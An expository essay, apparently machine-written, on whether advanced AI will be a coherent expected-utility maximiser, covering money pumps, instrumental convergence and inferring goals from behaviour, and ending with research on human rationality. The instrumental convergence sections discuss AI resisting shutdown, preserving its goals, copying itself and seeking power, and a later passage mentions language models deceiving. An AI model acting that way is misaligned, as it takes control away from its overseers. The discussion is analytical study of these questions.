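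In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) sets a higher standard for money pumps, requiring that the agent end up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face. The book gives an argument of broadly this kind for each of the four axioms, but the one for continuity shows something weaker than a certain loss. An agent that refuses any risk of death will pay the same penny to avoid a chance of it, whether that chance is one in ten, one in a million or smaller still. The agent gets something it values for its penny, though the payment may look extravagant.

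### From losing money to removing flaws

Omohundro argues that markets and evolution both make agents more rational, because competitors profit from any irrational habit they discover. But this pressure only acts on weaknesses that somebody is already exploiting. A system that can rewrite its own code could search its design for every weakness that anyone might ever exploit, and it would have a reason to remove each one unless the repair took too many resources. A system that removed them all would be a perfect expected-utility maximiser.

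He also expects such a system to make its goals explicit. A machine that plays both chess and checkers has to decide how much each game is worth relative to the other. If it plans to modify itself, it also needs to know exactly what it wants later versions to care about, because a small mistake could make its whole future bad by its present standards.

*AI prediction case study 5* replies that the theorem does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become an expected-utility maximiser, and that Omohundro himself accepts that real agents can only be approximately rational. His argument therefore depends heavily on his proviso about the resources that repairs require. If the repairs take a lot of resources and the losses are small, a very intelligent system could sensibly leave its preferences as they are.

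### Whether incomplete preferences lead to losses

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes an earlier step, the claim that certain theorems show that any agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to choose a course of action that is worse for it in some way and better in none. Writers on AI safety had often made this claim, but Thornley found that none of the theorems they cited proves it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about losses at all. The Dutch book results are, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern bad choices, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

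Thornley concentrates on completeness. An agent can lack a preference between two things in two ways. If it is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to one makes it prefer that pot. But an agent choosing between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and still have none if a dollar comes with the egg. Thornley calls this second case a preferential gap, and an agent with even one such gap cannot be an expected-utility maximiser.

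A trader might be able to exploit the gap. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar, and the trader offers the album for both. The agent has no preference either way, so it may accept. The trader then offers the egg alone for the album, and the agent may accept again. If it accepts both trades, it has the egg back but has lost the dollar.

However, the agent's preferences do not force it to make both trades. Thornley suggests that it could follow a policy of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that has turned down the egg with the dollar would refuse the egg alone. Refusing would not go against any of its preferences, because it does not prefer the egg to the album.

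The proof that this policy always works assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming, and can predict its own later choices. Thornley argues that if the agent lacks this knowledge or foresight, its losses need not indicate any defect in its preferences.

The first assumption explains why the policy does not protect the agent in the original money pump. That agent turned down A to get C, so the policy would forbid it from trading C for B, which it likes less than A. But it prefers B to C, so refusing the trade would go against that preference.

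The result also affects the other axioms, because Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume complete preferences and so do not apply to an agent without them. Thornley concludes that money pumps give little reason to expect advanced AI systems to maximise expected utility. He does not show that such systems will have incomplete preferences.

A defender of the original argument could reply that Thornley's agent gradually comes to look like one with complete preferences, since each option it turns down limits what it will choose later. This may be true, but it does not help a forecaster much, because the preferences the agent seems to end up with depend on which offers come first.

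### Whether a capable system would avoid exploitation

Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also doubts that training and competition will turn every advanced agent into an expected-utility maximiser. He refers readers to Thornley and to a paper by the philosopher Adam Bales on whether AI will avoid exploitation. The case that it will is that developers will work hard to make their systems competent, customers will abandon incompetent ones, and AI systems may eventually help to improve their successors. Paying three dollars for nothing is a failure of competence, so these pressures should make money pumps rarer.

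Inconsistent preferences may not disappear, because they do an agent no harm unless someone exploits them. To run a money pump, someone has to know about the agent's inconsistent preferences, want to profit from them, and control the goods it wants to trade. Bostrom makes a similar point about Dutch books. An agent that does not expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by having some incoherent beliefs and saves the effort of sorting them out.

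Consistent preferences also protect an agent from only one kind of loss. Someone with perfectly transitive preferences can still lose money to fraudsters who lie, extortionists who make threats, and shrewd investors who are better informed. A developer might do better to spend effort on teaching a system to recognise fraud than on making its preferences consistent.

A system that repairs its own circular preferences can end up with a successor that acts against its current ones. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it breaks the circle by building a successor that prefers A to C. The successor will pay to exchange C for A, which the present system considers a change for the worse because it prefers C to A.

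Successful organisations often tolerate this kind of inconsistency. Imagine three directors who must choose between a factory, a merger and a dividend, and who rank them as follows:

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Dividend | Factory | Merger |
| Bob | Factory | Merger | Dividend |
| Carol | Merger | Dividend | Factory |

Two of the three directors prefer the factory to the merger, two prefer the merger to the dividend, and two prefer the dividend to the factory. Each director's preferences are transitive, but the board's majority preferences form a cycle. Many boards still decide by majority vote despite fierce competition between companies, presumably because these cycles rarely do much damage or because voting has other advantages.

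So the pressure towards consistency is probably real but uneven. It should be strongest in frequent dealings where other people can profit from a system's mistakes. An advanced AI may be very hard to cheat in ordinary trade and still have preferences that conflict in situations it rarely meets.

### What consistency leaves open

Even if every advanced AI maximised expected utility, a forecaster could predict very little from that fact alone, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. The driver circling between Memphis, Chicago and New York may enjoy the drive, or may want to be in each city on a particular day. More generally, assigning a utility of 1 to doing exactly what the agent did and 0 to everything else makes any agent a perfect maximiser, including the one that loses three dollars.

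The claim only has content if something limits what the utility function can be about. Economists set such a limit when they test whether a shopper is consistent. Suppose apples cost one dollar and pears two, and a shopper spends ten dollars on two apples and four pears, although four apples and two pears would have cost only eight. The next week the prices are reversed, and the shopper spends ten dollars on four apples and two pears, although the first week's basket would now have cost eight. If the shopper cares only about the fruit and always likes having more of it, no utility function fits both purchases, but it is easy to find one that does if the shopper's tastes may change from week to week.

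Andrews proposes using tests like this one on AI systems, since testers can check whether answers are consistent without knowing which answers are right. Experimenters have already begun to measure the preferences of language models. Andrews stresses that a system could pass every such test and still have terrible goals. Many different utility functions usually fit the same choices, which also makes it hard to infer goals from behaviour.

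Knowing the utility function is not always enough either. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, describes an imaginary superintelligent machine called Sia that wants only paperclips. Some researchers ask it to give them one paperclip. Yesterday they analysed its program and predicted whether it would agree, and if they predicted that it would, they gave it 100 paperclips in advance. Their predictions are never wrong, and Sia knows all this, but it does not know which prediction they made. Sia's gains and losses are as follows:

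| | They predicted that Sia would pay | They predicted that Sia would not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Sia pays one paperclip | +99 | −1 |
| Sia does not pay | +100 | 0 |

This is a version of Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the action that would cause the best results. Sia cannot change a prediction that the researchers made yesterday, and in either column it has one more paperclip if it does not pay, so it should refuse. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the action it would be most glad to learn it had chosen. If Sia learned that it was going to pay, it could conclude that it already had the 100 paperclips, so it should pay.

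On both theories, Sia should maximise expected utility, with the same utility function. The theories differ only in which probabilities to use. An observer who knew that Sia was perfectly consistent and wanted only paperclips would still not know whether Sia would pay.

Gallow adds an earlier stage, at which Sia can give up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing the prediction. An evidential Sia knows that once it hears the prediction, it will see no reason to give up the one paperclip. If it decides by working backwards from what it would do later, it gives up the 90, then the one, and has nine left. If it makes the best plan at the start and sticks to it, it gives up only the one and has 99 left. Philosophers disagree about which way of deciding is rational, and a forecaster would have to know which one Sia uses.

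### Why no finite mind can be completely rational

Complete rationality requires that all of a mind's beliefs be consistent. The most direct way to check this is a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false for the basic claims that make up the beliefs. The beliefs are consistent if at least one line of the table makes them all true. A table for n basic claims has 2^n lines, so ten claims require 1,024.

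In the 1980s the philosopher Christopher Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each line in the time light takes to cross a proton. He let it run for twenty billion years, then an estimate of the age of the universe, and calculated that it could not finish the table for 138 independent claims. The sum is easy to repeat:

- The table has 2^138 lines, or about 3.5 × 10^41.
- Light crosses a proton in about 5.6 × 10^−24 seconds.
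- Checking every line therefore takes about 2 × 10^18 seconds, or roughly 62 billion years.

Anyone who can find their way around a town has more than 138 beliefs. Each new claim doubles the work, so even with a computer a thousand times as fast, Cherniak could have added only about ten claims.

Truth tables are a crude method. Modern programs can quickly settle many much larger cases by exploiting patterns in the claims, but they do not guarantee a quick answer every time. For beliefs that involve "all" and "some", Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program, however long it runs, can always determine whether a set of statements is consistent.

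The number of possible plans grows in the same way. An agent with ten options at each of twenty steps has 10^20 possible plans, even before it considers how the world might respond. This is one reason a real agent can at best approximate an expected-utility maximiser.

Greater intelligence can therefore remove some inconsistencies but never all of them. It can also create new ones, because a mind that draws finer distinctions has more beliefs and preferences that can conflict.

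### Instrumental convergence

A mind that is not completely rational may still be partly predictable, because many intelligent agents are likely to pursue intermediate aims that help with almost any final goal. Bostrom calls this the instrumental convergence thesis and lists five such aims: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

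Omohundro thinks that a powerful chess robot would resist being turned off, because it could not play chess while off. Even a modest goal could lead an agent to seek resources without limit. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to recheck the count, as long as nothing else would serve its goal better.

The informal argument requires only a limited kind of rationality. The agent must have a goal that its future actions can affect, recognise that survival or resources would help, and act accordingly. Even the agent in the money pump could do this, since it needs to exist and have dollars to make its next trade. But the mathematical versions usually assume an expected-utility maximiser, so Thornley's doubts apply more directly to them.

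Gallow points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, if Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to acquire resources or improve its own mind would delay the milk.

To find out what Sia would be likely to pursue, Gallow supposes that its desires are picked at random from all the possible ones, with no bias towards any outcome. When Sia has only two options, each is equally likely to be the better one. With three or more, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. In one example with three options, the probabilities of Sia choosing each are 38, 33 and 29 per cent. This is because an option with a nearly certain result is more likely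 to be either very good or very bad by Sia's standards, whereas the good and bad possibilities in an uncertain option tend to cancel out.

Gallow finds two further biases when Sia makes a series of choices, one towards keeping its present desires and one towards options that leave it more choices later. The first supports one item on Bostrom's list, although Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, greater intelligence or resources. A new and disruptive machine might even leave less to chance by shutting itself down. Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would be catastrophic by default.

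Tarsney reaches a more favourable verdict on power, which he defines as the range of lotteries an agent can bring about. If one situation gives an agent every lottery that another does, and some more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first situation extends the agent's possibilities in every direction, almost any agent that cares about outcomes will choose it, and will give something up or take some risk to get it.

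Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict agents' choices when an observer knows nothing about their goals. His proof compares two abilities. With four possible outcomes, the first ability lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, leaving the other three at a sixth each. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster prefers the first ability, which guarantees it a satisfactory outcome, while the second gives it a five in six chance. An agent that is happy with only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a chance of a half instead of a third. Ranking either ability above the other would therefore fail to predict one of these choices.

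Tarsney and Gallow also seem to disagree about survival. Tarsney argues that a surviving agent could usually get whatever would have happened after its destruction by doing nothing, so survival only adds possibilities. He assumes that the agent cares about final outcomes, not how they come about. Gallow's agent, Sia, can also care about its own choices, so being destroyed and surviving to do nothing count as different outcomes, and Sia might prefer either. Anyone applying these results to a real system would need to know whether it has preferences about its own conduct, such as a reluctance to seize control. Training could create such preferences, but both models use randomly chosen goals, which don't reflect the effects of training.

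In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks what it means for an action to promote a goal. If a chess robot copies itself onto another machine, it may win more games than if it did nothing, but fewer than if it spent the time playing, so whether copying promotes its goal depends on which alternative we compare it with.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argues that the case for existential risk requires a strong version of the thesis, on which artificial agents would pursue power in ways that disempower humanity. It argues that neither the informal arguments nor the existing theorems establish this version. Tarsney notes that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would happily accept any topping another suggests, each has complete power over the pizza. People and machines are more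 likely to come into conflict if they want different things and will not give way.

The thesis predicts most about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power. That power would let an agent bring about nearly any outcome, so most expected-utility maximisers would want it unless their prospects were already excellent or the attempt would sacrifice a great deal. Tarsney thinks the thesis may predict relatively little in a world of many competing agents, where none can hope for that much control. Seeking power would then be risky and would close off other things an agent might want, such as a quiet life.

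## Mathematical results on inferring goals from behaviour

Tarsney and Gallow picked their agents' goals at random to model an observer who knows nothing about what an agent wants. Someone who has watched a system for months should be able to do better by inferring its goals from what it did.

Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning. It starts from behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a chosen reward and trains a system to earn it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that economists do much the same when they infer people's preferences from their choices. The method can work well. Barnes and colleagues applied it to 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and this improved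 the quality of the recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

Inferring goals from behaviour works for travellers because they mostly choose sensible routes. Behaviour depends both on what an agent wants and on how well the agent pursues it. If a driver takes the long way round, an observer who knows she is competent can infer she likes the view. Without that knowledge, the observer cannot tell whether she likes the view or is lost.

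### Three explanations of the same behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask how much an observer can learn about an agent's goals without assuming anything about its rationality. They divide the agent into a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An explanation pairs one planner with one reward function, and it fits if the pair produces exactly what the agent does.

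They give the observer an enormous advantage, which is to know what the agent would do in every possible situation. Suppose Ann drinks tea on weekdays and coffee at weekends, and the observer knows that she never makes an exception. At least three explanations fit:

- Ann is a perfect planner. Her reward function gives one point for doing what she does and nothing for anything else.
- Ann is a perfectly self-defeating planner, who always picks the action with the lowest score. Her reward function takes away a point for doing what she does and is otherwise zero.
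- Ann has no preferences. She follows a fixed habit, and would follow it whatever she wanted.

Ann's behaviour does not rule out any other goal either, because for every reward function, some planner would turn it into that behaviour. She may, for example, care only about world peace and be very bad at pursuing it.

Why Ann acts as she does matters to anyone who wants to help her, even if they already know everything she will do. Drawing on a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever a helper does, there is a reward function by which the helper falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall. Every reward function fits Ann's behaviour, so the helper cannot rule this one out.

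It also matters for predicting what Ann would do if she became more rational. She will carry on as before if she is already a perfect planner, but she will act differently if she is a self-defeating planner who stops defeating herself. An observer could therefore know everything about a system's present behaviour and still be unable to predict how greater rationality would change it.

### Why the simplest explanation does not settle it

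When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity as Legg and Hutter measured an environment's, by the length of the shortest program that describes it. They then argue as follows:

1. Anyone who has an explanation that fits can recover the behaviour by adding one short instruction, which is to apply the planner to the reward function. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
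2. Each of the three odd explanations of Ann consists of a description of her behaviour and a few extra lines, such as "give a point for doing this". They are therefore about as short as an explanation can be.
3. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function turns any explanation into its opposite, at the cost of a few symbols. If Ann plans fairly well and likes tea, there is an almost equally simple explanation on which she plans badly, to the same degree, and dislikes it.

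The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone could always invent a language in which the right explanation takes a single symbol. Counting the program's running time as well as its length does not help. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex rules out the three odd explanations, but a combination of them can still meet the requirement, such as one that treats Ann as a creature of habit in half of all situations and as a perfect planner in the rest.

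The minus signs make a practical difference when somebody acts on the reward function, even though an engineer can write the same program to maximise a score or to minimise a cost. For example, a robot that served Ann according to the reversed reward function would hide the tea.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation of a person is much more complex than the odd ones, because it has to include the exact size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to specify how much of each price reflected the person's tastes and how much came from the irrelevant digits.

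They do not prove this conjecture, and it is the weakest part of their case. A complicated explanation can still be the shortest way to describe complicated behaviour. Suppose the shortest program that behaves like Ann contains her wants and her faulty ways of pursuing them. The three odd explanations would have to contain that program too, plus their extra lines, so Occam's razor would favour the sensible explanation. But the sensible explanation would be shorter by only a few symbols, which is too small a margin for an observer to rely on because a slightly different programming language could reverse the result.

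### Noisy choices

Most practical methods avoid this problem by assuming that the agent is roughly rational, meaning that it chooses better options more often than worse ones but sometimes slips. A common version is the softmax rule. For a choice between two options, the probability of choosing the first is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−bd))

Here d is how much more the agent values the first option than the second, and b is how reliably it chooses the option it values more. If b is zero, the agent is equally likely to choose either option. If b is very large, it nearly always chooses the one it values more, and if b is negative, it tends to choose the one it values less.

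Suppose a household robot can clean either the kitchen or the bedroom each day, and it chooses the kitchen 73 per cent of the time. Rearranging the formula gives exp(bd) = 0.73 / 0.27, or about 2.7, so bd is about 1. This fixes the product of b and d, but neither of them separately:

| Explanation | Reliability (b) | Value difference (d) | Chooses the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak wish to clean the kitchen, pursued reliably | 10 | 0.1 | 73% |
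| Strong wish to clean the kitchen, pursued unreliably | 0.1 | 10 | 73% |
| Wish to clean the bedroom, pursued self-defeatingly | −1 | −1 | 73% |

Watching the robot for another year would give a more precise value for bd but would not separate the explanations, whereas an experiment might. If the observer starts rewarding the robot for cleaning the bedroom with extra battery charge worth exactly 1 to the robot, d falls by 1. The robot with the weak wish then cleans the kitchen only about 0.01 per cent of the time, while the one with the strong wish still cleans it 71 per cent of the time and the self-defeating one 88 per cent.

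The experiment works only because the observer already knows what the charge is worth to the robot. A robot that dislikes being charged (so the charge is worth −1), mildly prefers the kitchen and chooses sensibly (b = 1, d = 1) would clean the kitchen 88 per cent of the time, just as often as the self-defeating robot that likes being charged.

Economists often face the same difficulty and assume a value for one option. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues of people who read fiction in instalments. The study assumes that giving up on a story is worth exactly zero to the reader. If such an assumption is wrong, the model can still fit all past behaviour perfectly but wrongly predict how people would respond to, say, a new price.

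An observer who knows only that b is positive can learn which courses of action the agent prefers, though not how strongly it prefers them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that guessing the wrong positive value for b scales all the inferred values by the same factor, which preserves their order. Under the softmax rule, every other kind of error does more harm. For example, an observer who misjudges how much the agent discounts the future may rank its options wrongly. Assuming perfect rationality is riskier still, since Skalse and Abate show that no departure from that assumption is safe.

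The softmax rule also treats mistakes as random, so they average out over many choices, but many human mistakes are systematic. If someone buys crisps at the station every evening and regrets it every time, an observer using the rule will conclude that they are very fond of crisps.

The robot might not be making a mistake on the 27 per cent of days it chooses the bedroom. Economists usually assume that an agent always makes the best choice but sometimes has reasons the observer cannot see, such as a spill on the bedroom floor. Some computer scientists assume instead that the agent likes variety. For a single choice, both assumptions lead to the same formula as random error, so an observer cannot tell from the percentages which of the three explanations is right.

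### When the environment changes

Even if an observer knows how rational an agent is, the agent's behaviour in one environment may reveal little about what it would do in another. For example, an agent might keep pressing the button on a machine that dispenses tea half the time and coffee half the time because it wants tea, coffee or both. If the machine started to dispense only coffee, whether the agent kept pressing would depend on which of these it wanted.

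Skalse and Abate prove that two explanations of an agent's behaviour can agree in one environment and disagree after a tiny change to it. Suppose an agent can press a button that gives either tea or coffee. On one explanation, it values tea at 1,001 and coffee at −999, and on the other, it values them the other way round. With equal odds, a press is worth 1 on average on both explanations, so the agent presses. If the chance of tea rises to 51 per cent, a press is worth 21 on the first explanation and −19 on the second, so the agent still presses only if the first is right.

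Cao and colleagues proved that watching an agent in two sufficiently different environments can reveal its reward function up to a constant, provided the agent follows a rule like softmax. This method fails if nobody knows how rational the agent is. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setup, the observer has already seen the agent in every environment and still cannot choose between their three explanations of it.

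Bellot and colleagues study what an observer can predict after granting the agent a great deal of competence. They make four assumptions:

- The AI acts on an internal model of what causes what.
- In the environment where it trained, the AI is right about what each decision would lead to. They call this grounding.
- The AI chooses whatever its model ranks highest in expected utility.
- The observer can see that utility and knows how each decision turned out in training.

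Their medical AI satisfies all four. It has to choose a treatment for patients whose blood pressure a second drug holds at a fixed level. Out of every 100 patients in training, 40 had that blood pressure naturally. Treatment A cured all 40 of them, and treatment B cured 20. Nobody has seen what would happen to the other 60 if a drug brought them to the same level. The AI's model may imply that A would cure all of them or none, and the same is true of B. So if all 100 had their blood pressure held at that level, the AI may expect A to cure anywhere between 40 and 100 of them, and B anywhere between 20 and 80. These ranges overlap, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

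The result depends on how unusual the new situation is. If 90 of the 100 patients naturally had that level of blood pressure, and A cured all 90 while B cured 45, the ranges would be 90 to 100 for A and 45 to 55 for B, and the observer could be certain that the AI would choose A. Training in more environments also narrows the ranges. But if the AI knows that something about the patients has changed but not how, the observer can never rule out any decision.

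Real systems are unlikely to satisfy all four assumptions, so Bellot and colleagues also relax them. The table shows how far the AI's expected cure rate for A could exceed the one for B. A gap of 1 means the AI expects A to cure everyone and B to cure nobody, and a gap of −1 means the reverse.

| What the observer assumes | Lowest possible gap | Highest possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| All four assumptions hold | −0.4 | 0.8 |
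| The AI's beliefs about training may be slightly wrong (by up to 0.1 in total probability) | −0.55 | 0.88 |
| The AI pursues its own idea of health, which agrees at least 90% of the time when the official measure shows a patient is healthy | −0.64 | 0.82 |
| The observer does not know how the AI's goal relates to the official one | −1 | 1 |

In the last row, the observer can infer nothing about the new setting from behaviour. An AI that chooses only approximately the best option is also harder to predict, because the observer can rule out a treatment only if the other is better by a clear margin.

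These worst-case results show which models of the AI remain possible, without ranking them by likelihood. A doctor with some knowledge of blood pressure might reasonably judge one of them more likely than the others. Incomplete knowledge may also be enough for safety if it rules out the one dangerous decision.

Some questions cannot be answered from behaviour, even with all four assumptions. One is whether the AI believes it treats people fairly, meaning that a patient would have done equally well as a member of a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any behaviour is compatible with the AI believing this.

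### Evidence from training

The developers of an AI system have an advantage over someone inferring a stranger's goals, because they chose the rewards it trained on and can test it as often as they like. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes using this advantage to collect examples of behaviour on tasks where the reward is already known. A program can then learn from these examples how behaviour relates to goals, including any characteristic mistakes, and use this to infer the goal in tasks where it is unknown.

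This assumes that the agent makes the same kinds of mistakes on both sets of tasks, and that it was pursuing the known reward on the first set. A system may instead have learned to pursue something that correlated with the reward in training, like the medical AI with its own concept of health.

Tests can reveal an agent's beliefs more easily than its goals. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent can achieve many different goals set by an observer, the observer can reconstruct an approximate model of the environment from the agent's choices alone. The reconstruction is more accurate when the agent is more competent or can handle goals with more steps. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this result to agents that cannot see everything around them and sometimes act at random.

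In this respect, greater skill makes an agent easier to understand. But the proof assumes that the agent pursues whatever goal the observer sets, so it does not show what the agent would pursue if no one set its goal.

### Evidence from inside the system

Looking inside an agent can distinguish goals that lead to the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, who has been betting confidently. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Alice calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare hands.

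Alice may want the money, in which case she has worked out from the cards that Bob is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him by flattering his ego, in which case she has taken his confidence as a sign that he does have them. These goals are opposites in this hand, and Alice is rational either way.

If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above a half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below a half. Reading the code would tell the two versions apart only if the part labelled as an estimate from the cards really is one. Brains and trained neural networks have no such labels, so researchers first have to work out what each part represents.

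Finding the mechanism may not be enough either. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports experiments on what causes language models to deceive. Some provided evidence of an internal mechanism, but none established that the deceptive objective was the model's own rather than supplied entirely from outside. A forecaster needs to know whether an objective would persist under different instructions, even if its origin may not matter.

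### Evidence from shared psychology

The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, yet people constantly infer each other's goals and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that they cannot have learned these assumptions from observation alone. For example, when a friend who has been saving for a house loses the money in a casino, hardly anyone concludes that she wanted to be poor. Philosophers have made similar assumptions explicit, as in Dennett's intentional stance or Donald Davidson's principle of charity, under which an interpreter assumes that a speaker is mostly right and consistent.

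Such assumptions work best when the observer and the agent are alike. They can also work for animals, because an observer can be fairly sure about an animal's basic drives. A dog wants food, so if it heads for the kitchen whenever its owner leaves the room, it probably believes there is food there. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that observers of language models lack this starting point, because researchers disagree about what drives the models have, if any. The observer has to guess both the goals and the beliefs, and many combinations of the two can fit the same behaviour.

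Asking the model does not solve the problem, because its answer is more behaviour to interpret. An observer can compare a person's words with their actions, but a model that only holds conversations has no actions apart from its words. When it contradicts itself, it is unclear which statement reflects what it believes. Models that write and run software provide better evidence. If one reports that a program works and then keeps searching it for errors, it probably does not believe the report, at least if it wants the program to work.

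## Tests of intelligence and rational thinking in people

To infer what someone wants from what they do, an observer needs to know what kinds of mistakes they make. Since the early 1970s, when Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began publishing their experiments on judgement, psychologists have described dozens of ways in which people depart from logic, probability theory and their own interests. They have also tested whether people with high IQ scores make fewer of these mistakes. In general they do, but how many fewer depends on the mistake and on how researchers measure it.

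In these studies, intelligence means a score on an IQ-type test or a close substitute, such as the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Rationality means doing well on problems that test whether people reason soundly, keep their preferences consistent and weigh evidence fairly.

### Dysrationalia

Stanovich coined "dysrationalia", by analogy with dyslexia, for the inability to think and behave rationally despite adequate intelligence. He traces it to two causes in *Rational and Irrational Thought*, in Scientific American.

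One reason people make reasoning errors they are able to avoid is that they are "cognitive misers", who tend to use whatever way of thinking takes the least effort. Suppose Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? More than 80 per cent of people answer that they cannot tell, because they do not know whether Anne is married. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is not, and if she is unmarried, Jack, who is married, is looking at her. Most people can work through both cases if "cannot be determined" is not one of the options, so they have the ability but do not think to use it.

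The other cause is a lack of what the cognitive scientist David Perkins called "mindware", the rules and procedures a person has to learn to think well about certain problems. Probability theory is an example. People can also acquire bad mindware. For example, someone may reason correctly from an astrologer's tables and plan their week badly as a result.

This account is based on a model of the mind with three parts. The first consists of fast, automatic processes that supply an initial answer. The second can hold that answer back and work out a better one, which is the capacity IQ tests measure. The third, which Stanovich calls the reflective mind, determines whether a person makes that effort. It includes habits such as collecting information before deciding and matching the strength of an opinion to the strength of the evidence. People taking an IQ test know that they should think hard,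 so their scores show little about whether they do so when nobody has asked them to.

### What the tests ask

One standard problem concerns a virus that infects one person in 1,000. A test for it always detects the virus in people who have it, but also comes back positive for 5 per cent of people who do not. If someone picked at random tests positive, how likely are they to have the virus?

The most common answer is 95 per cent. To find the right one, imagine testing 1,000 people. One of them has the virus and tests positive. Of the other 999, about 50 also test positive. So only one of the 51 people with a positive result is infected, or about 2 per cent. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer:

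P(virus | positive) = (0.001 × 1) / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.02

People who answer 95 per cent have ignored the base rate, which is how common the virus is. The arithmetic is easy for anyone who knows that the base rate matters.

Another problem gives the results of a medical trial. Of the patients who received a new treatment, 200 improved and 75 did not. Of those who did not receive it, 50 improved and 15 did not. The improvement rate was therefore lower with the treatment (73 per cent) than without it (77 per cent). Most people still conclude that the treatment works, because 200 is the largest number and most of the treated patients improved.

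### When intelligence helps and when it does not

Writing for the British Psychological Society, Stanovich and his colleague Richard West put the correlation between intelligence and many tests of probabilistic and scientific reasoning at roughly .20 to .35, where 0 means two scores are unrelated and 1 means they rise in perfect step. Intelligent people tend to do better on these tests, but many still do badly.

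Stanovich and West found almost no relationship between intelligence and susceptibility to several well-known biases when each person saw only one version of a problem. In a framing experiment, for example, one group might read that 90 per cent of patients survive an operation and another that 10 per cent die. If the first group favours the operation more, the wording has influenced people, and researchers can compare its effect on people with high and low intelligence scores. People who see both versions have a hint that their answers should match, and more intelligent people are more likely to notice and act on it.

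The two psychologists used the same design to study "myside bias", the tendency to favour one's own side when judging evidence and arguments. They told one group of Americans that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and that the United States was considering a ban. They told another group that the same was true of the Ford Explorer, and that Germany was considering a ban.

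| | German car in the United States | Ford Explorer in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Would ban sales | 78.4% | 51.4% |
| Would ban it from the streets | 73.7% | 39.2% |

A reluctance to tell another country what to do may explain some of the gap. But Stanovich reports that myside bias is almost unrelated to intelligence, at least among university students.

Myside bias also seems to be independent of open-mindedness. Stanovich and Toplak measure open-minded thinking with a questionnaire that asks people whether they agree with statements such as "People should always take into consideration evidence that goes against their beliefs". People who score highly do better on many reasoning problems than others of equal intelligence, and are less superstitious. But they are no better at avoiding myside bias, even though avoiding it seems central to having an open mind. One explanation is that people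 answer such questions with easy cases in mind, such as which supermarket has the better deli counter, where most of us would gladly change our view, and don't think of harder ones, such as whether we voted for the right candidate.

People also tend to see biases in others that they do not see in themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. West, Meserve and Stanovich reported in 2012 that more intelligent people did not have a smaller blind spot, and if anything had a slightly larger one.

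Intelligence may also make some biases worse, because clever people are better at finding reasons for what they already think. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that Dan Kahan and colleagues published in the 2010s. They gave Americans a table of results much like the one for the medical trial. Some participants read that the table was about a skin cream, and others that it was about the effect of a handgun ban on crime. People who were good with numbers were better at interpreting the skin cream results. On the handgun ban, their advantage appeared mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so liberals and conservatives who were good with numbers disagreed more than those who weren't.

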